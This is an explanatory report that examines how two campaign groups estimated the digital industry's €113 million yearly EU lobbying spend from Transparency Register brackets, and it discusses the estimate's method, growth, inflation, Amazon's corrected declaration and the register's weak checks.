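# The 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl tally of tech lobbying in the EU

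## What was counted, and how was the €113 million calculated?

In September 2023 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, estimated that the digital industry spends €113 million a year on lobbying the institutions of the European Union, up from €97 million in their 2021 estimate. The total is the sum of what 651 companies and business associations declare for EU lobbying on any subject. It includes no separate amount for artificial intelligence, although Corporate Europe Observatory tied the figure to the AI Act, the EU's general law on the technology, which was being negotiated at the time.

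Both groups campaign for stricter lobbying rules. Corporate Europe Observatory, in Brussels, researches and opposes corporate influence on EU policy. LobbyControl, in Cologne, does similar work on Germany and the EU and is funded by membership fees, donations and foundations. They first measured the digital industry's lobbying in *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021), which set out the method that the 2023 tally reuses. The 2021 study's recommendations include a stronger and better-equipped lobby register, limits on lobby meetings when one side dominates them, and legal instruments for breaking up digital monopolies. A large total helps the groups' case for these changes, but it is based on public entries that the companies wrote themselves, so anyone can look up what a given firm declared.

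The 2023 tally came out as two short texts rather than a new full report. LobbyControl's *Lobbying power of Amazon, Google and Co. continues to grow* (2023) is an article with a brief note on method at the end. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) is a press release whose notes to editors give the rule for adding up the figures. Most coverage dates from Monday 11 September 2023. LobbyFacts' *Latest Stories*, a press list on a website that the two groups run, lists both the LobbyControl article and a Euronews report under that date, and The Next Web (2023) covered the figures the same day. Agence Europe (2023), a news agency, dates the publication to Friday 8 September. The groups have since repeated the tally and reached €151 million, according to The Brussels Times' *Big tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels claims report*.

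The €113 million and the 16.5 per cent rise in spending are figures for the whole digital industry, including chipmakers and telecoms operators. Corporate Europe Observatory's subtitle attributes the rise to "Big Tech", but that term usually means Google, Amazon, Meta, Apple and Microsoft, which are only part of the industry.

### The register behind the figure

The groups took all their spending data from the Transparency Register, the EU's public database in which organisations that lobby its institutions declare their costs, staff and interests. The register's current rules come from the European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021), between the European Parliament, the Council and the European Commission. The agreement defines lobbying broadly, to include meetings with officials, answers to consultations, campaigns, events, position papers and commissioned research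 aimed at influencing EU policy, legislation or decisions. It excludes legal representation in proceedings, replies to an institution's direct request for information, and unplanned encounters.

Registration is legally voluntary, but it is hard to avoid for anyone who wants access. Members of the Commission and their private offices meet only registered lobbyists, and the Parliament requires registration for long-term passes and for speaking at committee hearings, according to the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines* (revised April 2024). The register held almost 13,000 organisations by October 2024, according to Transparency International EU's *Deep pockets open doors* (2024).

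Organisations must declare different information depending on whose interests they promote. Companies and trade associations estimate their yearly spending on EU lobbying and choose a bracket, which is a range in euros. Consultancies and law firms that lobby for clients declare their revenue from each client, also in brackets. Organisations without commercial interests, normally charities, think tanks and similar groups, declare their whole budget and main funders, but not their lobbying costs. The 2023 tally is based mostly on the brackets that companies and trade associations choose for themselves.

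A company estimates its lobbying costs by adding up pay for the staff who lobby, a share of office costs, campaigns and advertising, travel and event fees, outside consultants, and a share of its trade association membership fees. The guidelines give the example of a company with 25 employees, office costs of €100,000, and lobbying that takes up five full-time equivalents (two half-time staff count as one). It should enter five twenty-fifths of its office costs, or €20,000. If a trade association spends 60 per cent of its time on lobbying, each member should enter 60 per cent of its fee. The association also declares its own lobbying costs, so the same money can appear in the register twice. The rules explicitly allow this, so a tally that adds company and association figures together can count that money twice.

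A company declares a single cost bracket for all its EU lobbying in a year. It also has to list the laws and proposals it tries to influence, but not how much it spent on each. If a company worked on the AI Act, competition rules and a cybersecurity law in the same year, nobody can work out from the register how much of its spending went on AI.

Registrants must renew their entries every twelve months, using data from their most recent financial year with closed accounts. If a registrant misses the deadline, the register automatically suspends the entry and deletes it after another 15 working days. A joint secretariat, staffed by the three institutions, screens new applications, can ask for supporting documents and can remove registrants after an investigation. Under the European Union's 2021 agreement, registrants remain responsible for the accuracy of their entries, and Bank and colleagues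 warn that very few checks take place.

### Which firms count as digital

On 12 April 2021, Bank and colleagues searched the register, filtering for companies and groups with an interest in "digital economy and society". The search returned 1,277 organisations, and they reran it in May and June to catch new registrations and changed cost figures. The results were much too wide to serve as a list of the digital industry, because firms in energy, finance, defence and transport follow digital policy too, so they had to draw up the list themselves.

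They then applied a definition under which a firm belongs to the digital industry if it provides digital technology or services, such as hardware, software, telecommunications or information services. The wording they relied on, a "business model based on digital goods or services", comes from a 2017 paper by Rumana Bukht and Richard Heeks on measuring the digital economy. Amazon and Airbnb meet this definition. The team left out consultancies, banks, investment firms and holding companies unless it judged them to have a special focus on the digital economy, as it did with the consultancy Accenture. It also left out publishers, postal companies, and radio and television. Someone else could have drawn the line elsewhere. As drawn, the total includes the entire budget of a telecoms operator that lobbies mainly about mobile frequencies but nothing from a broadcaster that lobbies on the rules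 for online platforms.

Because the search filter might miss relevant firms, the team checked its list against others. It added companies from the Forbes ranking of the top 100 digital companies, and members of two international trade associations, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Business Software Alliance, if they had an entry in the register. It also added the members of five European associations (DigitalEurope, dot.europe, EuroISPA, CCIA Europe and IAB Europe), whether or not they were registered. This brought in firms such as Bayer, Bosch and Kyocera as companies with a special interest in the European digital market.

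The team counted 612 companies, groups and business associations that lobby on digital policy, but the €97 million covers the spending of only some of them. It left 69 companies out of the sum because they operate mainly in other sectors. Another 84 had no entry in the register, and 18 had an entry without cost data. Including Bayer, one of the 69, would have added at least €3.5 million, the study's figure for Apple, which ranked below Bayer among the register's corporate spenders at the time.

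Bank and colleagues do not state how many actors remained, but the number is between 441 and 510. Subtracting the 84 and the 18 leaves 510 actors with usable cost data. The sum covers 441 actors if all 69 firms from other sectors were among those 510, and more if some of the 69 had no cost data.

It is less clear how the associations were selected. The team's search covered only companies and groups, and the annex on method describes no separate step for choosing associations. Elsewhere, the study gives a percentage based on 599 companies, which would leave 13 associations among the 612, though it does not state this explicitly.

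### What changed in 2023

For the new figure, the groups again used the register's data, as it stood in August 2023. They accessed it through LobbyFacts, their website for archiving and ranking that data. According to LobbyFacts' *Disclaimer*, the site copies the register's data file once a day, including any errors, so it does not provide a separate measurement.

According to LobbyControl, the groups updated the 2021 list by first removing smaller companies that had since left the register. They then repeated the steps of the 2021 study to find newcomers and added many companies, particularly start-ups, that work on artificial intelligence, financial technology or digital identification. The list grew from 612 to 651 entries, but LobbyControl does not say how many were removed or added. Each listed company's whole declared lobbying budget counted towards the total, whether it was an AI start-up,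 a phone maker or a cable company.

LobbyControl also does not say how many of the 651 actors were included in the spending total. If the groups followed the 2021 method exactly, they again excluded firms from other sectors and had no cost figures for unregistered ones. In 2021, somewhere between 441 and 510 actors counted towards the total, or 72 to 83 per cent of the list. The 2023 texts do not show whether the share stayed in that range. It is therefore a mistake to divide €113 million by 651 and treat the result, about €174,000, as the average budget of a digital lobbyist.

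Most of the data in the 2023 tally refer to 2022, and some entries are one or two years older, because registrants report a closed financial year and update only annually. The 2021 study had the same lag. Comparisons "from 2021 to 2023" therefore use the register as it stood in those years, but mostly cover spending from earlier ones. For instance, Corporate Europe Observatory dates Apple's two figures to 2020 and 2022.

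The EU reformed the register between the two readings. The new agreement took effect in July 2021, a few weeks after the 2021 study's last search, and all registrants had to re-enter their details in a new format between 20 September 2021 and 19 March 2022. The daily files lacked some of the financial data until 13 May 2022, and LobbyFacts shows nothing for the months in between. The €97 million therefore comes from the old register and the €113 million from the new one, which uses different brackets.

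### From brackets to a total

The new table for companies and associations, in an annex to the European Union's 2021 agreement, has 33 brackets. The lower brackets span fewer euros than the higher ones, but they are mostly wider in proportion to the sums involved.

| Declared yearly cost | Width of the brackets | Top of the bracket above its bottom, in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| under €10,000 | a single bracket | no meaningful percentage, since the bottom is zero |
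| €10,000 to €99,999 | three brackets, starting at €10,000, €25,000 and €50,000 | 150, then 100 |
| €100,000 to €999,999 | €100,000 | 100, falling to 11 |
| €1 million to €2,999,999 | €250,000 | 25, falling to 9 |
| €3 million to €6,999,999 | €500,000 | 17, falling to 8 |
| €7 million to €9,999,999 | €1 million | 14, falling to 11 |
| €10 million and more | open-ended | no limit |

Adding up these entries requires choosing a number within each range, and the groups use the lowest. *Overview lobby expenses*, a separate LobbyControl table of the world's largest companies, gives the example of Meta, which declared between €8,000,000 and €8,999,999 and is counted at €8 million. Meta was also the biggest corporate spender in the register at the time of the tally, so no digital company had reached the open-ended bracket, where the lowest figure could understate spending by any amount.

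The only exception is the lowest bracket, which starts at zero. Using that figure would leave every small registrant out of the total, so the groups enter €5,000, the middle of the range. The same LobbyControl table lists the chipmaker TSMC at that amount.

Suppose the digital industry consisted of Meta and four small firms, all four of them invented:

| Registrant | Declared bracket | Counted as | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
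|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | €8,000,000 to €8,999,999 | €8,000,000 | €8,000,000 | €8,999,999 |
| App developer | under €10,000 | €5,000 | €0 | €9,999 |
| Identity-check start-up | €10,000 to €24,999 | €10,000 | €10,000 | €24,999 |
| Payments firm | €50,000 to €99,999 | €50,000 | €50,000 | €99,999 |
| Software company | €200,000 to €299,999 | €200,000 | €200,000 | €299,999 |
| Total | | €8,265,000 | €8,260,000 | €9,434,995 |

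The groups' rule gives a total of €8,265,000. If every declaration is correct, the true total could be anywhere from €5,000 lower to about €1.17 million (14 per cent) higher. Most of that gap comes from Meta. The four small firms count for €265,000 but could have spent up to €434,996, which is 64 per cent more. A total that includes many small registrants is therefore proportionally less exact than a total for a few very large ones.

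The groups call their estimate conservative for this reason, and as far as the brackets go they are right. The rule can overstate spending only in the €5,000 entries, which add little to the total. If a quarter of the 651 actors were in the lowest bracket, they would account for about €0.8 million of the €113 million. Because of this convention, LobbyControl reports, as the 2021 study did, that some companies spend less than €5,000, although the register has no dividing line at that amount. A company in the lowest bracket may have spent €300 or €9,900, and the groups chose to count either as €5,000.

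The bracket table from before the reform is harder to find. The European Parliament's *Interinstitutional agreement on the transparency register* (2014), which governed the register until 2021, required companies to estimate their annual costs, but its printed grids cover only consultancies' turnover and revenue per client. The declared figures show that the old brackets for large companies were narrower. TruePublica's *Google* quotes an early declaration of €4,250,000 to €4,499,999, a range of €250,000. Bank and colleagues count Microsoft at €5,250,000 and Google at €5,750,000, whereas the new table's brackets around those amounts start at €5 million, €5.5 million and €6 million.

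The change in brackets affects any comparison between the two years. A company that spent €5.8 million in both would have counted as €5.75 million under the old brackets and €5.5 million under the new ones. Google's figure fell from €5.75 million to €5.5 million, the amount The Next Web reports for 2023, but its actual spending may not have fallen. For the largest spenders, the coarser brackets can only lower the later total, so they cannot have caused the rise from €97 million to €113 million and may have hidden a little of it. It is not clear from the 2014 agreement whether the brackets for smaller firms also changed.

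Neither group published a maximum total alongside the €113 million. Transparency International EU does give a range for the whole register. It puts the declared yearly spending of all registrants at between €1.6 billion and €2.4 billion, so the upper figure is 50% higher than the lower.

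## Who accounts for the total, and how much did lobbying grow?

Ten companies account for about €40 million of the €113 million, or 35 per cent. According to LobbyControl, three quarters of the companies spend less than €200,000 a year on EU lobbying. A quarter spend less than €5,000, which in practice means the register's lowest bracket. Bank and colleagues reported the same two thresholds in 2021.

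LobbyControl concluded that lobbying power had become more concentrated in the large corporations. But the top ten's share of total spending had changed little since 2021, when they spent €32.75 million of €97 million, or 34 per cent.

### The largest companies

Two telecoms operators, Telefónica of Spain and Deutsche Telekom of Germany, entered the top ten in 2023. The American chipmaker Qualcomm overtook the Chinese equipment maker Huawei to take fifth place.

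| Company | 2021 study | 2023 tally | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | €5.5 million | €8 million | +€2.5 million |
| Apple | €3.5 million | €7 million | +€3.5 million |
| Google | €5.75 million | €5.5 million | −€0.25 million |
| Microsoft | €5.25 million | €5 million | −€0.25 million |
| Qualcomm | €1.75 million | €4 million | +€2.25 million |
| Amazon | €2.75 million | €2.75 million | none |
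| Telefónica | €1.5 million | €2 million | +€0.5 million |
| Deutsche Telekom | €1 million | €2 million | +€1 million |
| Together | €27 million | €36.25 million | +€9.25 million |

Each amount is the bottom of a bracket, so the changes are approximate. Apple's 2021 bracket was €3.5 million to €3.75 million, according to AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*. Its 2023 bracket was €7 million to just under €8 million. Apple's declared spending therefore rose by between €3.25 million and about €4.5 million.

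The small falls at Google and Microsoft probably result from the register's wider new brackets. If Microsoft spent €5.3 million in both years, its figure would have dropped from €5.25 million to €5 million. Either company may have spent slightly more or slightly less, and it is impossible to tell which from the register. Amazon's declared spending cannot have changed by more than €250,000, because the new brackets around €2.75 million are still only that wide.

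The 2023 amounts also depend on when the groups consulted the register. They used the August version, which listed Microsoft at €5 million. A separate LobbyControl table from December 2023 listed Microsoft at €7 million. That change alone would have raised the total to €115 million and the increase since 2021 to almost 19 per cent.

According to LobbyControl's article, Meta's spending rose from €5.75 million, while Corporate Europe Observatory gives the starting figure as €5.5 million. The lower figure is almost certainly right. Bank and colleagues put Facebook, as the company was then called, at €5.5 million in their charts, and their top-ten total of €32.75 million adds up only with that amount. (Their summary has €5,550,000, which looks like a typing error.) Google's figure in 2021 was €5.75 million, so LobbyControl may have copied the wrong line. The mistake makes Meta's increase look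 like 39 per cent instead of 45, and Tech.eu's *The impact of big tech* (2023) repeats it.

### Which companies drove the increase

LobbyControl attributes the increase mainly to large corporations "such as Google, Amazon and Meta". Of these three, only Meta declared more than in 2021. Their combined declared spending rose by €2.25 million, or 14 per cent of the €16 million increase. The combined figure for all five Big Tech companies rose by €5.5 million, about a third of the increase.

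Meta, Apple and Qualcomm together added €8.25 million, just over half of the increase. Large companies did drive much of the growth, but LobbyControl named two that did not and left out Apple and Qualcomm, which contributed the most besides Meta. Qualcomm, which makes chips for phones, is not usually considered part of Big Tech.

The other €7.75 million came from Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica and many smaller spenders. Corporate Europe Observatory says the growth was concentrated in the top 25 per cent of companies. These figures are compatible with that, but the top quarter includes every company with a budget of roughly €200,000 or more, most of which are far smaller than Meta.

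LobbyControl links the growth to the amount of digital legislation in progress. It lists the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act (which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors and customers), and the Digital Services Act (which covers illegal and harmful content online). The company figures cannot show which of these laws contributed most to the growth.

### Lobbyists, home countries and other industries

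Meta also had the most lobbyists. Companies declare their staff in full-time equivalents (FTE), and LobbyControl gives 2023 figures for seven of them:

| Company | FTE in 2021 | FTE in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 14 | 17.05 |
| Huawei | 19 | 11 |
| Intel | 8.25 | 10 |
| Google | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| Amazon | 5 | 8 |
| Apple | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| IBM | 6.75 | 7.25 |

Google and Amazon each declared about 60 per cent more lobbyists, while their declared spending stayed roughly flat. The staff figures therefore support LobbyControl's claim about these two companies better than the spending figures do. Huawei lost eight full-time equivalents, nearly as many as Google, Amazon and Apple gained together. LobbyControl reports that Meta replaced Huawei at the top but does not mention the size of Huawei's decline.

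The whole industry had 699 full-time equivalent lobbyists in 2023, according to The Brussels Times. This figure isn't comparable with the 1,452 lobbyists in the 2021 study, because Bank and colleagues appear to have counted people, including those who lobby part-time. For example, they counted more than 140 lobbyists at the top ten companies, while the same companies' full-time equivalents add up to 87.

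Just under 20 per cent of the companies in the 2023 tally are headquartered in the United States, almost the same share as in 2021. Germany, France and the United Kingdom each account for around 10 per cent. LobbyControl says these three shares fell slightly, but "around 10" is too rough to show a trend, since Germany's share had been 14 per cent and France's 8. Chinese companies make up less than 1 per cent. TikTok declared €900,000 and Alibaba €600,000, well above the amount for a typical company but far below the amounts for the largest American ones.

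These shares count companies regardless of size, so they understate the American share of the spending. Big Tech and Qualcomm alone account for €32.25 million, or 29 per cent of the total. Bank and colleagues pointed out that counting by head office may also understate the number of American companies, because some register through European subsidiaries, such as Amazon's in Luxembourg.

Corporate Europe Observatory adds that the ten largest digital companies outspent the ten largest in the car industry and in finance, but gives no amounts for those industries. In the 2021 study, the top ten digital companies spent €32.75 million, compared with €17.75 million for the top ten in chemicals, €12 million in finance and €9.85 million in the car industry.

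Comparing top tens favours industries in which a few big companies lobby under their own names. In finance, more of the money seems to go through associations. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), which ranks both companies and associations that declare €1 million or more, puts technology at €73 million and finance at €66.75 million, a lead of 9 per cent. Three of the largest recent increases in finance came from associations, including the Association for Financial Markets in Europe and the French banking federation.

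### Prices and a changing sample

The 16.5 per cent increase is not adjusted for inflation, which was unusually high over the period. Most of the €97 million was spent in 2020, and most of the €113 million in 2022. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, put inflation at 2.9 per cent in 2021 and 9.2 per cent in 2022, according to The Brussels Times' *EU annual inflation more than tripled in 2022, study finds*.

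Neither group published an inflation-adjusted figure, so the one here is this report's own calculation from Eurostat's inflation rates. Prices rose by 12.4 per cent over the two years (1.029 × 1.092 = 1.124), so the €97 million was worth about €109 million in 2022 prices. The rise from €109 million to €113 million is a real increase of 3.7 per cent. Inflation accounts for about €12 million of the €16 million nominal increase.

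The increases at Meta, Apple and Qualcomm are much too large for inflation to explain. Without these three companies, the total rose 9 per cent, from €86.25 million to €94 million. After adjusting for inflation, the rest of the industry declared about 3 per cent less than in 2021, even though the list had grown longer.

The real increase depends on which years are used to adjust for inflation. Hardly any company could have declared its 2023 costs by August of that year, so the years in which the groups published, 2021 and 2023, are the wrong ones to use. Prices rose by 16.2 per cent between those years, which would put the real increase close to zero. Entries older than 2022 make the calculation slightly less precise. Consumer prices are also an imperfect guide to lobbying costs, which include salaries, offices and consultants' fees.

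Some of the increase may also come from companies that the groups had not counted before, since the list grew by 39 entries. If each of the 39 spent €5,000, they added about €0.2 million. At €200,000 each, they added €7.8 million, almost half of the increase. The lower end is more plausible, because LobbyControl describes many of the newcomers as start-ups. But 39 is only the net change, and the groups would need to follow the same companies through both years to tell how much of the increase came from new spenders and how much from higher spending.

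Xpert.Digital, an industry blog, has since reported a lower count for 2023, of 565 digital companies and associations in the register. MINCOM, Cuba's communications ministry, quotes the same number from the two groups' 2025 edition. The remaining 86 of the 651 were probably organisations without a register entry, like the 84 in the 2021 list. If so, the number of registered actors rose by 7 per cent, from 528 to 565, and average spending per registered actor rose by about 9 per cent, again less than prices did. This average is rough, because the groups leave some registered companies out of the total.

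The 2021 reform of the register is less likely to have inflated the increase. Besides widening the largest companies' brackets, it stopped organisations that describe themselves as non-commercial from declaring lobbying costs. LobbyControl suspects that some business groups have wrongly described themselves this way, and any digital association that did so would have dropped out of the 2023 total. However, some registrants may have calculated their costs more fully when they re-entered their details, which could have added to the increase.

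### After 2023

The groups repeated the tally in October 2025 and found a total of €151 million. That was an increase of 33.6 per cent since 2023 and 55.6 per cent since 2021, according to Stieffatre (2025) in *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. The top ten spenders accounted for €49 million, according to Kroet in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*.

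| | 2021 study | 2023 tally | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | €97 million | €113 million | €151 million |
| Top ten | €32.75 million | €40 million | €49 million |
| Top ten's share | 34 per cent | 35 per cent | 32 per cent |
| Registered actors | 528 | 565 | 733 |
| Lobbyists (FTE) | no comparable figure | 699 | 890 |

Inflation accounts for much less of the increase this time. EU Reporter's *Key figures on Europe* gives EU inflation as 6.4 per cent in 2023 and 2.6 per cent in 2024. If most of the 2025 data cover 2024, prices had risen by 9.2 per cent since the 2023 tally, and declared spending had grown by 22 per cent in real terms (original calculations). On these figures, most of the real growth since 2021 came after the 2023 tally.

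Much of the growth came from new registrants. The number of registered actors rose by 30 per cent, while average spending per actor rose by only 3 per cent. Stieffatre mentions the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI among the newcomers. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the director-general of DigitalEurope, told The Brussels Times that her association had grown because manufacturing, defence, healthcare and other European industries were becoming digital. DigitalEurope, whose members include most of Big Tech, had entered the top ten after increasing its spending by €1.2 million.

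Amazon had the largest increase of any company, €4.2 million, but it corrected its declaration in the meantime, so part of the increase may reflect reporting rather than spending. Meta and Microsoft each added €2 million. Microsoft's increase had already appeared by December 2023, a few months after the groups collected their data for the earlier tally. The top ten's share of the total nevertheless fell, reversing the slight concentration that LobbyControl had criticised in 2023.

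The €73 million for technology in the June 2026 lobby league covers only the 23 companies and associations that declare €1 million or more. The groups' industry total of €151 million also includes hundreds of smaller spenders, so the lower figure does not indicate a fall in spending. Corporate Europe Observatory's *When industry wish-list becomes policy* (2025) gives the comparable figure for February 2025 as €67 million, so the amount declared by the largest spenders rose by about 9 per cent.

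LobbyControl puts the increase for the 23 organisations at 57.8 per cent since 2020. Unlike the industry totals, this figure follows the same organisations over time. But the groups selected them by their size in 2026, so a company that had cut its spending to below €1 million since 2020 is missing. This makes growth look stronger than it was for all the companies that were large in 2020.

By October 2026, Amazon and Meta were each spending close to €10 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million, according to a *Financial Times* analysis reported in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026). Google was spending €4.5 million, less than in either 2021 or 2023. Meta's entry is now in the register's open-ended top bracket, so the groups will keep counting the company's spending as €10 million even if it spends twice that.

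## How close is the figure to what the industry really spends?

The digital industry probably spends more than €113 million a year on lobbying the EU, because most of the known errors in that figure make it too low. Several of the errors can't be measured, so nobody can say how much more the industry spends. The amounts below are rough estimates made for this report.

| Source of error | Effect on the total | Possible size |
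|---|---|---|
| Counting the bottom of each bracket | too low | at least €6 million, if true costs average mid-bracket |
| Companies that declare less than they spend | too low | unknown; about €2 million in the best-documented case |
| Companies without a register entry | too low | €0.4 million to €17 million |
| Lobbying of national governments on EU laws | too low | unknown |
| Undeclared money for think tanks and universities | too low | unknown |
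| Association fees counted twice | too high | about €4 million at most |
| Lobbying on non-digital subjects | too high only as a measure of digital lobbying | unknown |

### Spending that the total leaves out

The 2023 tally counts spending as zero for companies without a register entry, probably 86 of the 651 it covers. If each spent €5,000 on EU lobbying, the total is €0.4 million too low, and at €200,000 each it is €17 million too low. The lower end is more plausible, because a company that lobbies heavily usually wants the access that registration brings. But unregistered companies can still lobby a good deal. The European Court of Auditors (2024) found that no EU institution requires lobbyists to register before meeting staff below the rank of director-general.

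Lobbying of national governments may be a larger gap. National ministers negotiate EU laws in the Council, so a company can try to influence those laws in Berlin or Paris. The EU Transparency Register's guidelines cover attempts to influence EU policy "regardless of where they are carried out", but Bank and colleagues warn that the data often leave out such lobbying.

Some companies spend large sums on lobbying at national level. The Dutch research centre SOMO and the two groups behind the tally examined Amazon's declarations. According to SOMO's *Feeling pressure, Amazon ramps up its EU lobbying*, the company spent at least €3.6 million on lobbying in Germany and France in 2022, more than it declared for the EU. heise online's *Lobbying* gives German figures for 2023 of €1.7 million for Google, €1.66 million for Microsoft, €1.44 million for SAP, €1.23 million for Amazon, about €1 million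 for Meta and €0.81 million for IBM. Together they come to €7.8 million, equal to 7 per cent of the EU total. It is not clear how much of this national spending went on EU matters, because the sums also include lobbying on purely national laws. In Ireland, companies do not have to disclose a lobbying budget.

Money for think tanks and academics is harder still to trace. Companies decide for themselves how much of their fees to such organisations counts as lobbying. Amazon declared links to more than 60 business associations and 15 think tanks and forums, but SOMO found that it also funded two think tanks it had not listed, the Centre for European Policy Studies and the Centre for European Reform. Amazon also funds the Toulouse School of Economics and a competition programme at the European University Institute in Florence. Outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon's declared lobbying bracket includes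 any of this money.

Other spending falls outside the register's definition of lobbying. A company does not have to count what it spends on submissions in an EU competition case, and Amazon has hired economics consultancies for these. It should count adverts only if they are part of a campaign on EU policy. SOMO reports that in 2022 Amazon ran a television advert in Germany and Austria, worth €19 million, about a happy employee working on renewable energy. That is about seven times what the company declared for EU lobbying. Few people would call such an advert lobbying, but the groups regard image campaigns as part of Amazon's strategy for protecting its power, and including them would make the total much higher.

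### Amazon's correction

Amazon is the best-documented case of a company that apparently declared too little. On 24 November 2023, two months after the tally, Corporate Europe Observatory (2023) announced that it would file a joint complaint with LobbyControl and SOMO because Amazon's declared budget looked too low.

The suspicion that Amazon under-reported its EU lobbying spending seems reasonable. According to SOMO, 13 lobbying firms accounted for 77 per cent of Amazon's EU lobbying budget in 2022. If the budget was between €2.75 million and €3 million, that left €630,000 to €690,000 for everything else. Amazon would have had to use this to pay for the equivalent of eight full-time lobbyists, their offices, travel and events, and a share of the fees for its many associations.

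Four left-wing members of the European Parliament summarised the complaint in a written question to the Commission, *Enquête faisant suite aux infractions au code de conduite des institutions européennes* (Chaibi, Aubry and colleagues, 2024). They date the complaint to 28 November 2023 and list three allegations: that Amazon under-declared its spending by several hundred thousand euros, did not name all the think tanks it funded, and worked with lobbying firms that were missing from the register.

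Amazon then raised its figure twice. In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reported that the company's entry had gone up from €2.75 million to at least €4.5 million. It reached €5 million later that year, according to Kroet's *Amazon's EU lobbying spend hits €5M*. The increase from €2.75 million is 82 per cent, not the 45 per cent given in the article, which is the difference as a share of the new figure.

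Kroet describes the €5 million as a correction of Amazon's spending for 2023, but the €2.75 million was almost certainly the figure for 2022. The groups found it in the register in August 2023, before Amazon could have closed its 2023 accounts. In February 2024, Amazon's entry still gave a figure for 2022, which Brussels Signal's *EP bars lobbyists for Amazon despite US firm's €18 million influence budget* (2024) reports as €3 million. By March, Corporate Europe Observatory was citing the register for Amazon's 2023 payments to consultancies.

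The increase to €4.5 million therefore seems to reflect a new financial year as well as any improvement in reporting. Only the last €0.5 million looks like a correction within the same year. Some of the earlier increase was probably real growth, because Amazon went from 13 lobbying firms in 2022 to 20 in 2023, and the complaint alleged a shortfall much smaller than €2.25 million. There is no sign that Amazon restated its 2022 figure, which the €113 million total includes.

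The register's secretariat notified Amazon of the complaint in December 2023 and had several exchanges with the company about its consultants and think tanks. It asked Amazon to declare its relationship with the two missing think tanks, and two consultancies, Telage and Leading Edge, added Amazon to their client lists. A letter from the secretariat confirmed the new spending figure, according to Kroet, who mentions no penalty or formal finding of a breach. (In February 2024 the European Parliament had barred 14 Amazon lobbyists, but because the company had failed to attend hearings and site visits about working conditions.)

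Amazon told Kroet in a statement that it worked with trade associations and think tanks on issues that matter to its customers and sellers, and that it updated its register entry in line with the guidelines. The statement did not explain the higher figure.

If Amazon really spent €5 million in 2022, the 2023 tally would rise by €2.25 million, or 2 per cent. If every registrant had under-declared by the same proportion, the industry would have spent about €205 million. That is an extreme assumption, because the groups singled out Amazon for a declaration that looked wrong, so its case is a poor guide to the average company.

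### What could make the total too high

Association fees can be counted twice, once in the member company's spending and once in the association's. The guidelines allow this to avoid underestimating what registrants spend. Figures from the 2021 study can be used to estimate an upper limit on the double counting. The ten largest digital associations declared €3.5 million between them, led by DigitalEurope with €1.25 million. The study's list probably included only about three more associations, all smaller. If the associations' spending grew at the same rate as the industry's, it came to about €4.1 million in the 2023 tally, or 3.6 per cent of the total. The double counting is probably lower than that, because DigitalEurope also collects fees from members such as Bayer and Airbus, whose main business is in other sectors.

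Consultants' fees cause much less double counting. The groups left most consultancies out of the tally, so those fees count once, in the client's own figure. Including the consultancies would have counted most of Qualcomm's lobbying budget twice, for example, because the company spent almost 75 per cent of it on consultancies at the time of the 2021 study.

Duplicate entries could also inflate the figure. LobbyFacts warns of several hundred cases in which an organisation registered again under a new number. Most of these are probably old entries in the archive, since the Court of Auditors found only five duplicates among the 12,653 registrants in October 2022. The secretariat corrected those five.

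The €113 million total also includes lobbying that has nothing to do with digital policy. Amazon, for instance, met senior EU officials about sustainable transport and employment, and hired four firms to work on a product safety regulation. This spending belongs in a total for all the industry's EU lobbying, but it makes the figure too high as an estimate of spending on digital laws, or on the AI Act in particular.

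### How well the register is checked

The Court of Auditors examined the register for 2019 to 2022, a period that largely overlaps with the tally's data. It concluded that the register was useful but had weaknesses that made lobbying less transparent.

Missing figures were rare. In the October 2022 data, the auditors found 27 registrants that had not declared lobbying costs when they should have. Accuracy was a bigger problem. The auditors checked the EU grants that registrants had declared for 2021 against the Commission's accounts, and the amounts matched in only six of 135 cases. Grants are easier to check than lobbying costs because the Commission has its own record of the payments. The mismatches are a reason to distrust self-declared amounts in general, but they do not show whether companies overstate or understate their lobbying costs.

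The secretariat checked an average of 34 per cent of registrants a year, with the equivalent of ten full-time staff. According to the European Court of Auditors, the secretariat did not systematically use a software feature that flags inconsistent entries. The auditors also looked at 97 of its past checks and found details of the work done in only 49.

Removal from the register is the main penalty. The secretariat removed an average of 990 registrants a year for failing a quality check or missing an update, but only six removals between 2019 and 2022 followed a complaint and investigation. It cannot impose fines because the register is not based on legislation. In Germany, a lobbyist who deliberately makes a false entry can be fined up to €50,000.

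Complaints did not always lead to a thorough investigation either. According to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, the secretariat closed several cases in 2022 after accepting the registrants' written explanations and updated entries. CDE Almería's *Lobbying lawmakers* reports that the Ombudsman later found maladministration because the secretariat had not investigated the complaints meaningfully. *The Transparency Register*, a blog post by the European consumer organisation BEUC, adds that the Ombudsman told the secretariat to ask registrants for more information and, where necessary, check it against independent or public sources.

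The auditors recommended that the secretariat check every registrant at least once every three years and always follow up entries its software flags. They set a deadline of the end of 2025. They also wanted officials at director level and above to be meeting only registered lobbyists by July 2025, when the agreement behind the register was due for review.

Two reforms around the time of the audit improved information about meetings, but not about spending. Since November 2023, all members of the European Parliament have had to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists. A new version of the register, launched in April 2024, links these meetings to the lobbyists' entries.

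### Is "conservative estimate" a fair description?

Bank and colleagues list three weaknesses in the data. Companies write their own entries with very few checks, lobbying of national governments is often missing, and some figures are one or two years old. They used the register anyway because they considered it the best source available, and they thought its quality had been improving. LobbyControl's 2023 article repeats that companies write their own entries and that some figures are old, and refers readers to the 2021 study for the rest. Corporate Europe Observatory's press release mentions none of these weaknesses.

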